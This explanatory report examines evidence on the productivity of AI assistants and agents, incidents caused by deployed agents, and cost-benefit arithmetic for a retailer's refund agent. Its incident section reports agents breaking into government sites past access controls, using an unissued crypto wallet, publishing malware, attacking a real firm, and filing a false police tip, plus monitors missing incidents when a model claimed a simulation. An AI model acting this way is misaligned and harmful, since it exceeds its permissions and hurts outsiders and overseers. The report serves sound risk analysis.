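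The largest figure, an average of 26 minutes saved a day, comes from the study with the simplest design. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for three months, with no comparison group. Near the end, users reported in a survey how much time Copilot saved them each day, choosing from ranges that ran from under five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service calculated the average by taking the midpoint of each range and counting the top one as 60 minutes.

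Only 7,115 of the 20,000 people answered the survey. If everyone else saved nothing, the average saving for all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That assumption is pessimistic, but people who like a tool are probably more likely to fill in a survey about it. The calculation also assumes that respondents estimated their savings accurately, which METR's first trial gives reason to doubt.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and a comparison group of 2,535 without it, and asked how long they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails. Copilot users reported spending 10 minutes less. The gap stayed between 10 and 12 minutes when DWP adjusted for grade, age, type of job and other personal characteristics, but rose to 19 minutes when it also adjusted for interest in AI.

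DWP's explanation is that people who are keen on AI would spend longer on such tasks without Copilot, so the unadjusted gap understates the benefit. That could be right, but DWP gave licences to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated, and surveyed them only after they had used Copilot for several months. If using Copilot made people more interested in AI, adjusting for that interest could distort the estimate.

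The 19-minute figure is also ambiguous. DWP describes it as a daily saving across the eight tasks, but defines the underlying measure as an average, and its estimates for single tasks go as high as 26 minutes, so the figure looks like an average per task. However, eight such savings would add up to about two and a half hours a day, and only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. Either way, the figure can't be compared directly with the Government Digital Service's figure of 26 minutes.

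*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) estimated the time saved on individual tasks. For a week, 300 staff kept diaries of each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department then counted the time as a loss if the user didn't use Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

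This method detects waste that a survey about minutes saved would miss. It may count too much as waste, since an extra task can be worth doing even if nobody would have done it without Copilot. It also still depends on users' guesses about how long they would have taken unaided.

The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five without it. The Copilot users made presentation slides in about 11 minutes, compared with 18 and a half for the others, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. They summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with 42. The groups are far too small to be conclusive, but the slide results show why time savings mean little without a measure of quality.

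The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. But measuring productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so whether productivity changed remains unknown.

### Why faster tasks may not improve a firm's results

An agent that works well can still make little difference to a firm if it handles only a small part of the work. At Alibaba, a 16.8% time saving on the 5.8% of chats that were eligible for the agent comes to about 1% of total chat time, assuming those chats are about as long as others. Even an agent that finished them instantly couldn't have saved more than about 6%. To save more, Alibaba would have to give the agent chats it had classified as ineligible because they needed a person.

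Staff may also leave a tool unused. Lobentanzer reviews trials of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Scribes are closer to assistants than to agents, but hospitals bought them with similar hopes. A randomised trial with 238 doctors at UCLA compared two scribes with normal practice. One reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other, Microsoft's DAX, had no clear effect. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and about 15% never used theirs.

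Microsoft had publicly said that DAX saves five minutes per consultation. The UCLA trial doesn't strictly contradict this, because Microsoft's figure may cover more than writing notes. In another study, which wasn't randomised, doctors using DAX spent about 46 seconds less per patient on documentation. They also spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work had apparently moved to the evening.

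Work can also move to other people. If reviewers can't keep up, writing code faster mainly lengthens their queue. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers; the company sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing their changes, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

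The Faros figures don't prove that firms are losing overall. Reviewing may have taken little time to begin with, so a large percentage increase in it could add fewer hours than a small percentage cut in coding time saves. The figures also lack a randomly chosen comparison group of teams without AI. Lobentanzer similarly blames the slowdown in METR's original study on the time developers spent checking and fixing AI output. Becker and colleagues were less sure, because reviewing and cleaning up that output took only 9% of developers' time and they considered their evidence on causes speculative.

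Even when a time saving is real, its value depends on how people use the time. In the DWP trial, 89% of users said they spent it on other work. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used it for training or a lunchtime walk, which may benefit them but won't increase the department's output. A business reduces its costs only if it pays for fewer hours, and raises its revenue only if customers will pay for the extra work.

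A survey by METR suggests that AI can increase the speed of work much more than its value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly programmers and researchers, how AI had changed their work as of early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project, so the researcher probably would never have built it without AI.

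Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may well have been more willing to reply. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

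Other drawbacks take longer to appear. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that coding agents improve productivity but harm programmers' understanding. A firm would notice the productivity gain before the loss of understanding, which it would discover when something broke and nobody knew how the code worked.

### Evidence from firms and whole economies

Experiments inside large companies have found gains, though mostly with assistants rather than agents. Lobentanzer cites trials of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers completed about 13% to 22% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) a week at Microsoft and about 8% more at Accenture, a consultancy. The researchers who ran those trials stressed that the estimates were imprecise. Becker and colleagues also point out that a developer can raise the number of pull requests by splitting the same work into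 smaller pieces.

A study of 5,172 customer-support workers, also in Lobentanzer's review, found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers. The most experienced workers gained less, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. A firm with mostly senior staff would probably see a smaller gain than the average.

The evidence on whole firms comes mainly from executives' reports. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, and more than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither productivity nor employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey covers all kinds of AI, and much of the period came before agents worked well. Executives also can't observe how their firms would have done without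 AI. Comparing them with firms that don't use agents is a poor substitute, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early and would probably have grown faster anyway.

The effect is even harder to isolate in national statistics. Suppose agents save 15% of the time on tasks that make up 5% of a country's work, or 0.75% of total working hours. If that saving built up over three years, it would raise productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Measured growth often changes by more than that because of recessions, shifts between industries or later corrections to the data. A flat or strong year for national productivity is therefore weak evidence about whether agents work.

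## What harm have deployed agents done, and how well can the risk be measured?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published dozens of cases in which their AI agents did things nobody had authorised, such as breaking into a government website and sending police a made-up tip about a murder. The recorded damage is small, but nearly all the documented cases come from the two developers' own training and tests, often with the usual safeguards switched off. Much less is known about agents in ordinary use, because companies that use them to serve customers have little reason to publish their failures.

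### OpenAI's cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. All 19 are examples of misalignment, meaning that a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developer didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted.

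In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The site blocked its first request, and the agent found a way around the access controls, although the question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. A second AI model, which OpenAI used to grade the work, marked some of the agent's answers wrong and others right. Inconsistent grading can make the problem worse, because training reinforces whatever earns a good grade. In July OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has suggested that this may have happened because automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training.

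In the other critical case, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. A third agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, and used the money to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the agent described the funds as "effectively abandoned". The agent did this on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

The breach of a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has the fullest public timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and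 retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, or had deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and test runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, three months after the breach. OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

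Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the incident's direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". His government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. All four happened during security exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve secret data from a practice network. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

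In the incident that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The other two models also broke into outsiders' systems, though one of them stopped when it worked out that the systems were real.

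In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Six weeks later, it concluded that the reasoning was biased towards believing the systems were simulated and that the models had been reckless. Researchers had re-run parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's account to classify the incidents in August would have attributed them to faulty set-up.

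Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies.

The best-known case of this kind involved a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model reached the police site and submitted a tip, posing as someone who knew about a killing. The police system's notification went to spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything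 Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes how the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. According to these dates, however, nobody knew about it for 72 days, and Anthropic reported it nine days after finding it. A rule requiring prompt notification would have shortened the delay by about a week here and by about a month in the Medicare case. Only better monitoring could have removed the rest of either delay.

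### How much the small losses prove

There is a reasonable case that agents have done little harm so far. The documented losses are mostly stolen data, deleted records and the cost of cleaning up. Anthropic describes the impact of its October cases as minimal. It searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found nothing as bad as the four break-ins. Anthropic thinks such break-ins are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, because customers don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its released products have extra safeguards. In later tests of the safeguards, its new live monitors reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

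Some of the good outcomes were lucky, though. A spam filter, rather than an Anthropic safeguard, kept the false tip from reaching detectives. The model that stopped when it recognised real systems did so only once, and when researchers re-ran it from points in the same incident, it usually kept attacking. The losses also exclude most of the cost of responding. At the Australian agency, analysts worked overnight to check the Medicare breach, and the government then set up a taskforce and reviewed how it handles such incidents.

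The small losses are fairly good evidence that agents don't routinely cause disasters, even with some safeguards off. They are much weaker evidence about a severe failure that might happen once in ten million tasks, since one such failure could do more harm than all the published incidents combined.

### Why a count of incidents is not a risk estimate

To estimate a risk, an analyst needs to know how often something goes wrong and how bad it is when it does. Estimating how often requires a denominator, the number of occasions on which it could have gone wrong, and some idea of how many incidents nobody has found or published. The following invented figures all produce the same public count of 20 incidents.

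| Tasks that agents carried out | Share of incidents found and published | True number of incidents | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | All | 20 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 billion | 2% | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | All | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 million | 2% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The highest rate is 50,000 times the lowest. A retailer handling 200 refund requests a day would expect one incident every five days at the highest rate and one about every 700 years at the lowest.

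The measured rate of harm depends on the denominator, and there may be several published ones to choose from. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven model runs. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in its widest search gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and a model with no connection can't break into anything outside. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were among them, a rate of about 1 in 23,500.

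The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got a far higher figure with Mythos 5. It gave the model a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This figure may include behaviour less serious than a break-in, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, it measures how often one model did this in one setting, which the count of 19 doesn't. A retailer couldn't use any of these rates to predict how often a refund agent with no security task will misbehave. Driverless-car companies can report crashes per mile, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent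 unit for agents.

Reporting is also largely voluntary. In early September outside researchers described how OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It published the first six reports under that framework on 17 September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Those disclosures are useful, but OpenAI wrote the rules for them. Voluntary reporting also makes comparisons between companies unfair. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will probably publish more incidents than one that never looks, and a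 buyer who compares the two counts will wrongly prefer the developer that never looked.

Late detection distorts trends. The four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all dated from June, so June's total rose more than three months after it ended. October's total may likewise rise early next year. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and tests, so a real fall in incidents is plausible, but a low count for recent months can't confirm it yet.

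Anthropic's initial search left out a set of transcripts and so missed the fourth break-in, which happened in January and was discovered in August. Searching more transcripts helps only if the method used can detect an incident. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, it failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the systems as simulated, based on that reasoning. Incidents may therefore go uncounted when an agent gives a plausible reason for its actions.

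Counting incidents gives a wrongly completed form the same weight as a stolen database. Suppose 19 incidents cost £100 each and a twentieth costs £1 million. Missing the twentieth would lower the count by only 5%, but it would lower the estimated average loss from about £50,000 to £100.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers can't use incident counts to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, because no AI model has yet caused one. They also can't run enough trials to rule one out. By the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Developers instead have to argue from what they know about a model's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it.

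Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long argument of this kind. Its main steps are that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour. A model might still be misaligned only in particular situations, and Anthropic relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to address that risk. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour during tests weaker evidence.

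In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

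A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its tendencies, so inability is a sound reason for calling the risk low. But each more capable model weakens that reason. More of Anthropic's case might have carried over to the next model if it had rested mainly on showing that the models were well aligned, or that monitors would catch them misbehaving.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

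METR had much wider access to private data for a second review, published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold isn't yet a dependable trigger for stopping a deployment.

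Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole field has this problem. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests come from better models or from training that taught them to game the tests. She worries that plans for outside auditors are premature while companies aren't making standardised claims to audit.

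### Harms that one firm's records can't show

A retailer could record every mistake its refund agent makes and still miss some of the most important risks of wide deployment. One is correlated failure, where many copies of a model fail at the same time for the same reason.

Suppose 1,000 shops use refund agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and customers and banks can cope. If all the shops use the same model and a shared fault causes every failure, all 1,000 agents fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. In both cases, each shop records about one bad day in 100, so only someone who can compare dates across shops will see the difference.

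In the Opus 4.7 incident, one of Anthropic's break-ins, four separate runs of the same exercise attacked the same real company. The runs didn't coordinate, but they were copies of one model in the same situation, and they made the same mistake. Four runs in one faulty exercise are weak evidence about what would happen across a thousand firms, whose data and instructions would differ. But ordinary software already fails on many machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. One advantage of shared models is that a single correction can repair every copy.

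Agents can also create security risks for organizations other than the firm that runs them. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to outsiders, and one leaked login led to a database at another company. The Australian agency wasn't using OpenAI's agent either. Damage like this may not appear in the accounts of the agent's owner, who may not know about it. Attackers can also exploit agents, and a message that tricks one shop's agent into paying will probably work on other shops with the same model and similar instructions. Each new user therefore increases the reward for finding such a message.

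AI can also improve security. Information Age reported that in October researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and that the Australian government took several websites offline for repairs. The repairs caused some disruption, but attackers could have found the same flaws. Whether wider use of agents makes computer systems safer overall depends partly on how quickly their owners can install repairs, which a retailer's refund log doesn't record.

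Loss of human skill takes longer to appear. The best evidence so far comes from *(Im)Paired Programming*, which found harm to programmers' understanding. A refund desk's records would measure how well clerks and the agent do together, so the results could keep improving while the clerks forgot how to settle a courier dispute. The firm could test for this by having clerks handle a random sample of requests without the agent every few months, though it would give up some of the time saved. A firm needs these skills only if it expects people to catch the agent's errors or take over from it, but most plans for human oversight assume they will.

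The effects on workers are also hard to see from inside one firm. If the retailer cuts five clerks' jobs, its accounts show a lower wage bill, but not whether the clerks found other work or what it paid. Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives found little sign of large job losses so far, but executives know little about jobs that other firms decided not to create. The jobs that remain may change too, as they did at Alibaba, where workers had to take over frustrated customers from the agent.

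If many firms stop hiring junior clerks because agents can do the simple cases, each firm saves money and can still hire experienced people from elsewhere for a while. After some years there will be fewer experienced clerks for anyone to hire. No firm could have foreseen the shortage from its own results alone, because its savings were real and the shortage affected all the firms only later.

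## How is a cost-benefit assessment of an agent built?

A cost-benefit assessment adds up the gains and losses from using an agent, usually in money, and compares them with what would have happened without it. The arithmetic is easy, but firms go wrong, mainly by leaving out costs and by guessing how much it costs to check the agent's work and how often the agent fails severely, which they rarely know.

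### The calculation

An agent's net benefit over a year is

N × [(h + e₀L) − (a + v + e₁L)] − F − NsD − X

N is the number of cases. Inside the square brackets, the first part is the cost of a case without the agent and the second is the cost with it. A person costs h per case, while the agent costs a to run and v to oversee. Ordinary errors occur in a share e₀ of cases without the agent and e₁ with it, and each costs L on average. F is the set-up cost. Severe failures occur in a share s of cases, and each does damage D. X is the net harm to outsiders, which is negative if they gain.

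Suppose a large American retailer handles 100,000 refund requests a year and is considering an agent.

| Cost per case | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the request | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Checking | – | $1.00 |
| Ordinary errors at $40 each | $0.40 (1% of cases) | $0.80 (2% of cases) |
| Total | $5.40 | $2.30 |

The agent saves $3.10 a case, or $310,000 a year. Connecting it to the retailer's systems, testing it and training staff costs $150,000, which leaves a net saving of $160,000 in the first year. The agent saves money even though it makes twice as many errors as the clerks, because the extra errors cost only $0.40 a case.

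The $5.00 is a real saving only if the retailer pays for fewer hours or puts the time to equally valuable use.

First-year figures also leave out later costs and benefits. If nothing changed, the retailer would gain $780,000 over three years, because it pays for the set-up only once. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, recommends covering a proposal's whole lifetime, including the cost of winding it down. For the retailer, that means budgeting for the clerks it would have to hire if it abandoned the agent.

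### Severe failures and the break-even rate

The $160,000 assumes that the agent never fails severely. Suppose it could email the whole customer database to a stranger, at a cost of $2 million. The break-even failure rate is the rate of severe failures at which the expected costs equal the expected benefits:

$160,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.08 failures a year, or 1 in 1.25 million cases

At that rate, the retailer would have one such failure every twelve and a half years on average, and the agent would bring it no net gain over the long run. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 3.75 million cases without such a failure to show that the true rate is lower, which would take more than 37 years at its current volume.

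Clerks can leak a database too, so the comparison should count only the agent's failures beyond the clerks' rate. If clerks cause such a leak in 1 in 5 million cases, the agent's break-even rate rises to 1 in 1 million.

Now suppose the retailer restricts the agent's permissions without making it more reliable. The agent can open only one customer's record at a time, and its total payments have a fixed limit. If these limits cap the damage from a severe failure at $20,000, the retailer could afford eight such failures a year, or 1 in 12,500 cases. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 37,500 cases without a severe failure, a hundredth of the number needed without the limits. The retailer handles that many in four and a half months.

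The number of clean cases required is 3ND/B, where B is the net benefit before severe failures. This number is proportional to the damage, so limiting the damage reduces the evidence needed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument with a conceptual formula, in which expected harm is the product of the probability of failure, exposure, the agent's authority to act, and propagation. Propagation is the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. A firm can therefore reduce expected harm by narrowing the agent's authority or adding points where someone can catch a failure, even if the agent fails as often as before.

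*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reaches the same recommendation by considering how people judge risk. An agent's benefits build up slowly over many successes, but a failure such as a deleted database happens suddenly and is hard to reverse. One such failure can deter users more than its likelihood warrants. Limiting the worst outcome might reassure them even if a better average success rate does not.

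The cap has to cover repeated failures as well as single ones. A hundred failures at $20,000 each cost as much as the leaked database, and a shared fault or a trick that attackers copy could produce a hundred in a week. The retailer therefore needs a limit on total losses, such as a daily ceiling that stops the agent. Insurance wouldn't replace this limit, because it would cover the retailer's losses but wouldn't get the customers' addresses back from the stranger.

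Limits also cost money. If the retailer had to send 10% of requests back to clerks because of them, it would lose $31,000 of the annual saving, and the requirement would rise from 37,500 clean cases to about 46,500, which is still a small fraction of 3.75 million.

A break-even calculation treats an 8% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $160,000. If a $2 million loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm should require a failure rate much lower than the break-even rate.

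### Which inputs matter most

A retailer won't know any of these inputs exactly, so it should check how changing them affects the answer. The table shows the effect of making each input twice as bad while keeping the others the same. Severe failures cost $2 million in every row except the last.

| Change | First-year net benefit | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $160,000 | 1 in 1.25 million |
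| Running the agent costs $1.00 a case | $110,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Checking costs $2.00 a case | $60,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| The agent's error rate is 4% | $80,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| An ordinary error costs $80 | $120,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Set-up costs $300,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| There are only 50,000 cases | $5,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| A severe failure costs $4 million | $160,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |

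The number of cases and the set-up cost have the largest effects in the first year, so an agent that suits a large retailer may be a poor purchase for a small one. Among the costs that recur every year, checking has the largest effect. Doubling the damage from a severe failure has a smaller effect, but the retailer's estimate of that damage could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, while it can probably estimate its checking cost to within a factor of two.

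*The Green Book 2026* recommends calculating switching values, which are how far an input would have to move before the preferred option was no longer worthwhile. Assuming no severe failures, the retailer would break even in the first year if checking cost $2.60 a case or if the agent's error rate reached 6%. A manager who doesn't know whether the error rate will be 2% or 3% can still be fairly confident it will be below 6%.

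People who propose projects usually underestimate the costs and overestimate the benefits, so *The Green Book 2026* requires an explicit correction, preferably one based on how wrong the organisation's earlier forecasts were. If both set-up and checking cost the retailer 50% more than planned, the first-year benefit falls from $160,000 to $35,000.

The baseline can matter more than any of this. Suppose a better-written refund rule could settle half the requests for $0.40 each, including errors and set-up. The average cost without the agent would then be $2.90 a case instead of $5.40. An agent that handled every request would save only $60,000 a year, and the retailer would lose $90,000 in the first year. If the agent handled only the half that the rule couldn't settle, the retailer would instead gain $5,000. The large saving in the original example came partly from comparing the agent with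 an inefficient refund desk.

### What oversight costs

At a wage of $30 an hour, $1.00 pays for two minutes of a clerk's time, which is enough to compare a refund with the order but not to reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for software, where reading the changed code, working out what it should do and running the tests cost far more than clicking "approve".

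Each additional amount of checking also costs more than the last. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this mathematically, on the grounds that a quick look catches the obvious errors while the rest may require an independent calculation or an expert. In one of its example cost curves, the second half of the checking costs 40% more than the first, though this figure is assumed rather than measured.

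When the two-minute check finds an error, redoing the work is an additional cost. If the retailer's clerks catch errors in 3% of cases and redoing each of those cases costs $5.00, that adds an average of $0.15 a case, or $15,000 a year.

Some oversight happens before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, like the researchers themselves. The programmers set limits and wrote standing instructions before the agent began, planned tasks with it and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched it work. Planning took effort because they wanted tasks small enough to check afterwards. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. The sample is too small and specialised to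 show how much oversight costs a retailer, but the interviews do show that planning and repeat reviews take hours a retailer might forget to count.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that programmers saved time by taking shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Shortcuts lower the measured cost of oversight but may let more errors through, so a firm should estimate the two together.

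The supply of checkers is also a constraint. Checking 100,000 cases for two minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time clerks. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that companies often budget for AI licences before budgeting for the people who must check the output. An agent can double its output overnight, but the retailer can't train two more clerks that quickly. If the existing clerks work faster instead, checking will appear to cost less, but the checks will be less useful.

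The retailer could also decide that some checks aren't worth making. Ordinary errors cost $40 each, so a $1.00 check pays for itself on them only if it prevents at least 2.5 per 100 cases. If checks would reduce the agent's error rate from 3% to 2%, checking every case loses money unless it also prevents severe failures.

Checking only the riskiest decisions is often better. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the expected cost of a case as the sum of the cost of the agent's decisions, the extra cost of decisions sent to a person, and a penalty for errors in the rest. Suppose a refund takes ten decisions, each costing $0.05 if the agent makes it and $1.05 if a clerk does. Sending one decision to a clerk brings the total to $1.50, the same as in the retailer's budget. Sending a second adds $1.00, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected penalty for errors by more than $1.00.

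### Finding the cheapest mix of agent and human work

The AI company Scale AI published a method called READY in September 2026. It searches for the cheapest way to divide cases between an agent and human reviewers while meeting a reliability target. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 16 agents and 750 questions about hospital patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

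Each agent answered every question and stated its confidence. The method accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person, so two equations describe the results:

Reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

Cost per case = cost of running the agent + share reviewed × cost of a review

A higher threshold improves reliability but sends more cases to people. The researchers used half of the questions to find the cheapest threshold that beat the target by five percentage points. They then tested that threshold on the other half, since a threshold can look good by luck on the questions used to choose it. An agent qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above the target. Of the combinations of agent and target they tried, 95% qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46% would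 have qualified without it.

The main result is that two agents with nearly the same benchmark accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% because its confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. At $5.00 a review, a firm with 100,000 cases a year would spend $48,000 more on reviews with GPT-5.4. Across the 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

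Nobody reviewed the cases in the experiment, so that result depends on an assumption that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Chatrath and colleagues also repeated the calculation with other accuracy rates.

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Share reviewed, GPT-5.4 | Share reviewed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
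| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

Xue, Chatrath and Zhu point out in *Introducing READY* that the reviewers' accuracy limits the whole system. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, no threshold can push reliability above 90%, and every agent in the study needed people to review more than 90% of cases to reach a target of 85%. Reviewers' real accuracy could well be below 90%, because the method deliberately sends them the hardest cases. The difference between the agents is huge with poor reviewers and almost disappears with perfect ones, so a firm should measure its reviewers' accuracy before it uses READY to choose between agents.

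The share of cases reviewed is a noisy measure at any single target. Some agents state only a few confidence levels, so the method has few thresholds to choose from and may have to pick one that is stricter than necessary. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best confidence signal of the 16 agents but needed 61.9% of its cases reviewed. MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate but had a weaker signal, needed 33.9%. A simpler rule, which always sent "indeterminate" answers to a person, required slightly less review on average than using confidence alone, though the researchers had expected it to waste effort.

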